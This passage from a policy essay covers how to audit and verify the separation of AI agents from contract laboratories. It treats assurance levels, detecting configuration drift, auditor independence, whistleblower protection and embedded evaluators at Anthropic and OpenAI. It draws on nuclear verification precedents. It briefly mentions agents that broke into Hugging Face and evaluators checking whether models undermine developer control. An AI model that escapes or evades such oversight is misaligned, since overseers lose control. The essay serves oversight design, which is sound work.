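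Suppose the software company claims that its planning agent has no route to the contract laboratory. Auditors at AAL-2 could confirm that the company runs the model they tested, and that staff followed the approval rule in the cases they checked. This might satisfy an insurer or a business partner who is mainly worried about carelessness. But an AAL-2 audit would not reveal a second agent that the company had kept off its list, so a regulator who suspects deliberate cheating would need AAL-3.

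Rival states would need AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues describe as "treaty-grade" and designed to withstand well-funded cheating. Nobody can provide that level of assurance today. Governments could still monitor the laboratory's gateway closely, because it is much smaller than an entire AI company, but they would have to accept weaker evidence about everything else.

### An audit of the agent and the laboratory

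A full audit of the running example could include these steps:

1. **Documents.** The team collects the register of links, network diagrams, incident reports and a list of every version of the agent. The list must include internal versions and those built for single customers, because a company's best-known product may be better controlled than the others.
2. **Interviews.** Auditors separately ask engineers, the laboratory's manager and the night staff how an urgent order gets through when the manager is away. If the answers differ from the written procedure, the laboratory may have an unofficial route.
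3. **Architecture review.** Specialists trace everything the agent and the laboratory share, such as login services, storage and maintenance accounts.
4. **Live configuration checks.** The team compares the settings in use with the approved ones and sends the gateway a harmless order without a signature. A program then keeps repeating these checks.
5. **Surprise visits.** Inspectors arrive unannounced and compare the cables, seals and order log with the register.
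6. **Review after a change.** A new tool, model version or link suspends the part of the certificate it affects until auditors have examined it.

The last step matters because a harmless-looking change can create a forbidden connection. Suppose the software company gives its agent access to a shared calendar to arrange meetings. The laboratory's scheduling program reads the same calendar and turns some entries into robot runs. The agent can now order an experiment by creating an appointment, though neither company meant to connect their systems.

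Brundage and colleagues call this kind of problem configuration drift: the model stays the same, but changes around it make the audit out of date. A yearly report offers almost no protection against it. Suppose an administrator connects the agent to the laboratory once, for ten minutes. The chance of catching this depends on how often somebody checks:

| Checks in a year | Chance of catching the connection |
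|---|---|
| One, at a random moment | 0.002% |
| 300, at random moments | 0.6% |
| One every hour, at a random minute | About 17% |
| One every five minutes | Almost 100% |

These figures assume that each check is done honestly and takes only a moment. It would be safer to record every change to the settings as it happens and store the record where the operator can't edit it. Even this record would miss a link that bypasses the monitored settings, so the surprise visits would still be needed.

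Yearly or half-yearly reviews suit things that change slowly, such as who is responsible for approvals and whether staff feel able to object. Brundage and colleagues also recommend monitoring settings continuously and holding extra reviews after events such as a release or an accident. They want a certificate to weaken automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should treat the refusal as evidence against the company.

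### Who pays and chooses the auditors

An auditor who depends on a company for income may hesitate to criticise it. A fee that doesn't depend on the result helps, but the auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that charges one company $1 million for an AAL-2 audit would need almost $7 million in total fees to stay under 15%, which is hard when there are so few leading AI companies to audit.

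Letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and at AAL-3 Brundage and colleagues require that someone other than the audited company pay the auditors. An agreement could require every operator to pay a yearly fee and let the verifier assign the auditors. An operator could object to a team with a conflict of interest but could not choose its replacement.

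Governments could pay instead, although they currently spend little on such work. The main US agency for testing AI has a yearly budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. Even if the US agency spent its whole budget on AAL-2 audits, it could pay for at most fifteen a year.

Auditors can also lose their independence by working alongside the people they assess. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who are given a desk and invited to staff drinks start to see employees as friends. But Chiodo thinks access to people matters more than access to documents. Rotating auditors would probably be better than keeping them out of the building.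 Brundage and colleagues also recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they assess.

Auditors need oversight too. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the AI auditors, though her company sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements. Rival states are unlikely to trust a single oversight body, so each would probably want its own team.

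### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may know about a secret link that no auditor has found. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) counts whistleblower protection as a form of verification because it lets employees confirm or contradict what their employer claims. Suppose ten engineers know about a secret link, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 65%. If only three know, the chance falls to about 27%, so an operator who wants to cheat will involve as few people as possible.

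California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers. It also requires those developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how they use outside assessors, but it does not require them to commission an audit. No federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. That could change after the Democrats' large gains in the November 2026 elections. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting might win enough votes to override a presidential veto, but he is not certain.

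For segregation, the protection would have to cover the laboratory's staff and contractors as well as the AI company's employees, because a laboratory technician might be the first to notice orders arriving without the manager's signature.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team test that monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and give a board committee oversight of the results. The accord is voluntary. National Law Review notes that it sets no qualifications or independence rules for auditors and does not require anyone to publish the auditors' reports.

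The companies began to set deadlines on 3 December. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the first meeting of each board committee by the same date.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access like that of the company's own risk teams, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and internal tools. They can publish without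 prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and model design details.

Anthropic does not give every evaluator these rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with only METR in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosafety organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

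OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

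The evaluators' access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. One critic said no evaluator could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

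*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes limits on publication. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

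These restrictions would be a serious problem in an audit of segregation. If an engineer told Apollo about a secret link, Apollo would have to find independent proof or ask the company to confirm the accusation against itself. The programmes probably come closest to AAL-2, because the evaluators see internal material over weeks or months but generally can't examine whatever they like.

The accord, the evaluator programmes and SB 53 do not require anyone to check that AI components are separate. The nearest provision is the companies' 3 December promise to announce controls that stop models from accessing other systems "in unexpected ways". Such controls might have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but they would not apply to a company that deliberately connected its agent to a laboratory. No contract laboratories have signed the accord either.

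### The 1963 test-ban talks

Companies can limit what an auditor publishes, but governments can't control what a rival's inspectors remember. This problem helped to prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors might have to visit the site, which would also give them an opportunity for espionage. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

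Neither three nor seven inspections would have come close to guaranteeing that inspectors found a secret test. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 suspicious tremors in a year, five of which were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have about a 28% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven about 55%. In practice, inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors and do better. But governments could not calculate how much remaining doubt to accept, and an essay in War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgments. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

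An AI agreement could fail in the same way. The laboratory's network plans would help an inspector look for a hidden link, but they might also reveal customers' unpublished research. A government might refuse access for that reason even if it had no forbidden link to hide.

### Answers without the underlying data

Nuclear scientists have a partial solution called an information barrier. The gamma rays from a warhead show which forms of plutonium it contains and can reveal details of its design. A detector inside a sealed box measures the gamma rays, and a small computer compares the result with agreed limits. For example, it might check that plutonium is present and that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, which indicates material suitable for weapons. Inspectors see only a green or red light, and the device then erases its measurements. Britain and Norway built and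 tested prototypes.

The host fears that the device secretly stores data, so it usually keeps any device that has measured a real warhead. The inspectors fear that the host has added a hidden switch that always produces a green light, but they never get to take apart the devices that the host keeps.

Random selection makes it harder for the host to get a rigged device into use. Suppose the host supplies ten identical devices, and the inspectors pick one at random to use and three others to dismantle. The host's best strategy is to rig two. It succeeds if the inspectors use one of these and don't dismantle the other, which happens about 13% of the time. Dismantling all nine unused devices would reduce the host's best chance only to 10%, because it could rig a single device and hope the inspectors chose it. Supplying more devices would reduce the risk further.

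Because a flaw inside the processor could still escape notice, researchers at Princeton built an information barrier using the 6502, a processor from the 1970s that nobody would have had reason to sabotage to defeat such a barrier. The 6502 cannot run a modern AI model, but it could compare a short list of network addresses with the permitted ones. Checking segregation may therefore need much simpler equipment than checking what a model computes.

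For larger calculations, Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one side run agreed code on private data and prove the result without revealing the data. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes running such calculations in a data centre that both sides have verified. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* separates the collection of evidence from its analysis, which would take place on disconnected machines. In the running example, a program could compare the laboratory's orders with the manager's signatures and report only whether any were missing.

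Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if the inspector can keep asking questions. An inspector who asks whether a site has more than 500,000 chips, then halves the range after each answer, can find the exact number, up to a million, in 20 questions. So the agreement must set the questions in advance. As with recomputation, the list of orders also has to come from a source the laboratory can't edit, such as fingerprints taken at the gateway.

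### Verification between the United States and China

Information barriers address one part of the conflict between inspection and secrecy, but the essay in War on the Rocks warns that better monitoring can worsen another. Software better at detecting violations is also better at extracting secrets from the same records. For instance, the timing of reports from a data centre may show how often a company runs experiments, and a rival could learn more by combining the reports with satellite images and hiring records. Later software might also find secrets in data that looked harmless when a state handed it over. If states respond by sharing less, suspicions of cheating grow, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use them to demand more intrusive inspections.

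The essay's proposed safeguard is "filterability", meaning that the inspected side should be able to confirm what the monitoring system collected, kept and disclosed, instead of relying on inspectors' promises to ignore everything else. Whether monitoring of AI chips could meet this standard against a hostile state is still conjecture.

Panda and his co-author James McKeon argue that good verification means not planning around the worst case. In the 1980s the American negotiator Paul Nitze gave a practical version of this idea, arguing that verification was good enough if it revealed a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the cheater any benefit. The timing condition for segregation, D + R < T, follows the same reasoning.

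This standard helps with violations that build up slowly but is less reassuring if a single missed connection could cause a disaster. An agreement could tolerate some uncertainty about a company's unused network ports, but much less about a laboratory that can make dangerous pathogens. The secrecy problem should be smaller for segregation than for the agreement discussed in War on the Rocks, which would require both countries to declare large training runs. An inspector who checks a gateway needs to know which connections exist, but not how a company trains its best models. The secrecy problem returns if the inspector also has to rule out an agent hidden inside the laboratory.

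Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study the options together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they treat as complementary. In the running example, oversight could mean auditors interviewing the laboratory's staff, proof could mean cryptographic evidence that every order had a signature, and infrastructure could mean a monitoring device on the gateway. The researchers caution that the methods vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

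The two governments have agreed on much less. After their September 2026 summit, the American side announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* notes that neither includes verification or enforcement. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the emergency notification mechanism was still not operational in mid-November, although American officials planned further talks on warnings and ways to test advanced AI.

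Technical work could start before a treaty is likely. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly if governments later want to. Panda and McKeon propose an exchange between verification experts. There is a precedent from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. American and Chinese teams could begin with a far less sensitive exercise, using, for example, an empty laboratory and a harmless agent, in which one team hides a forbidden link and the other tries to find it.
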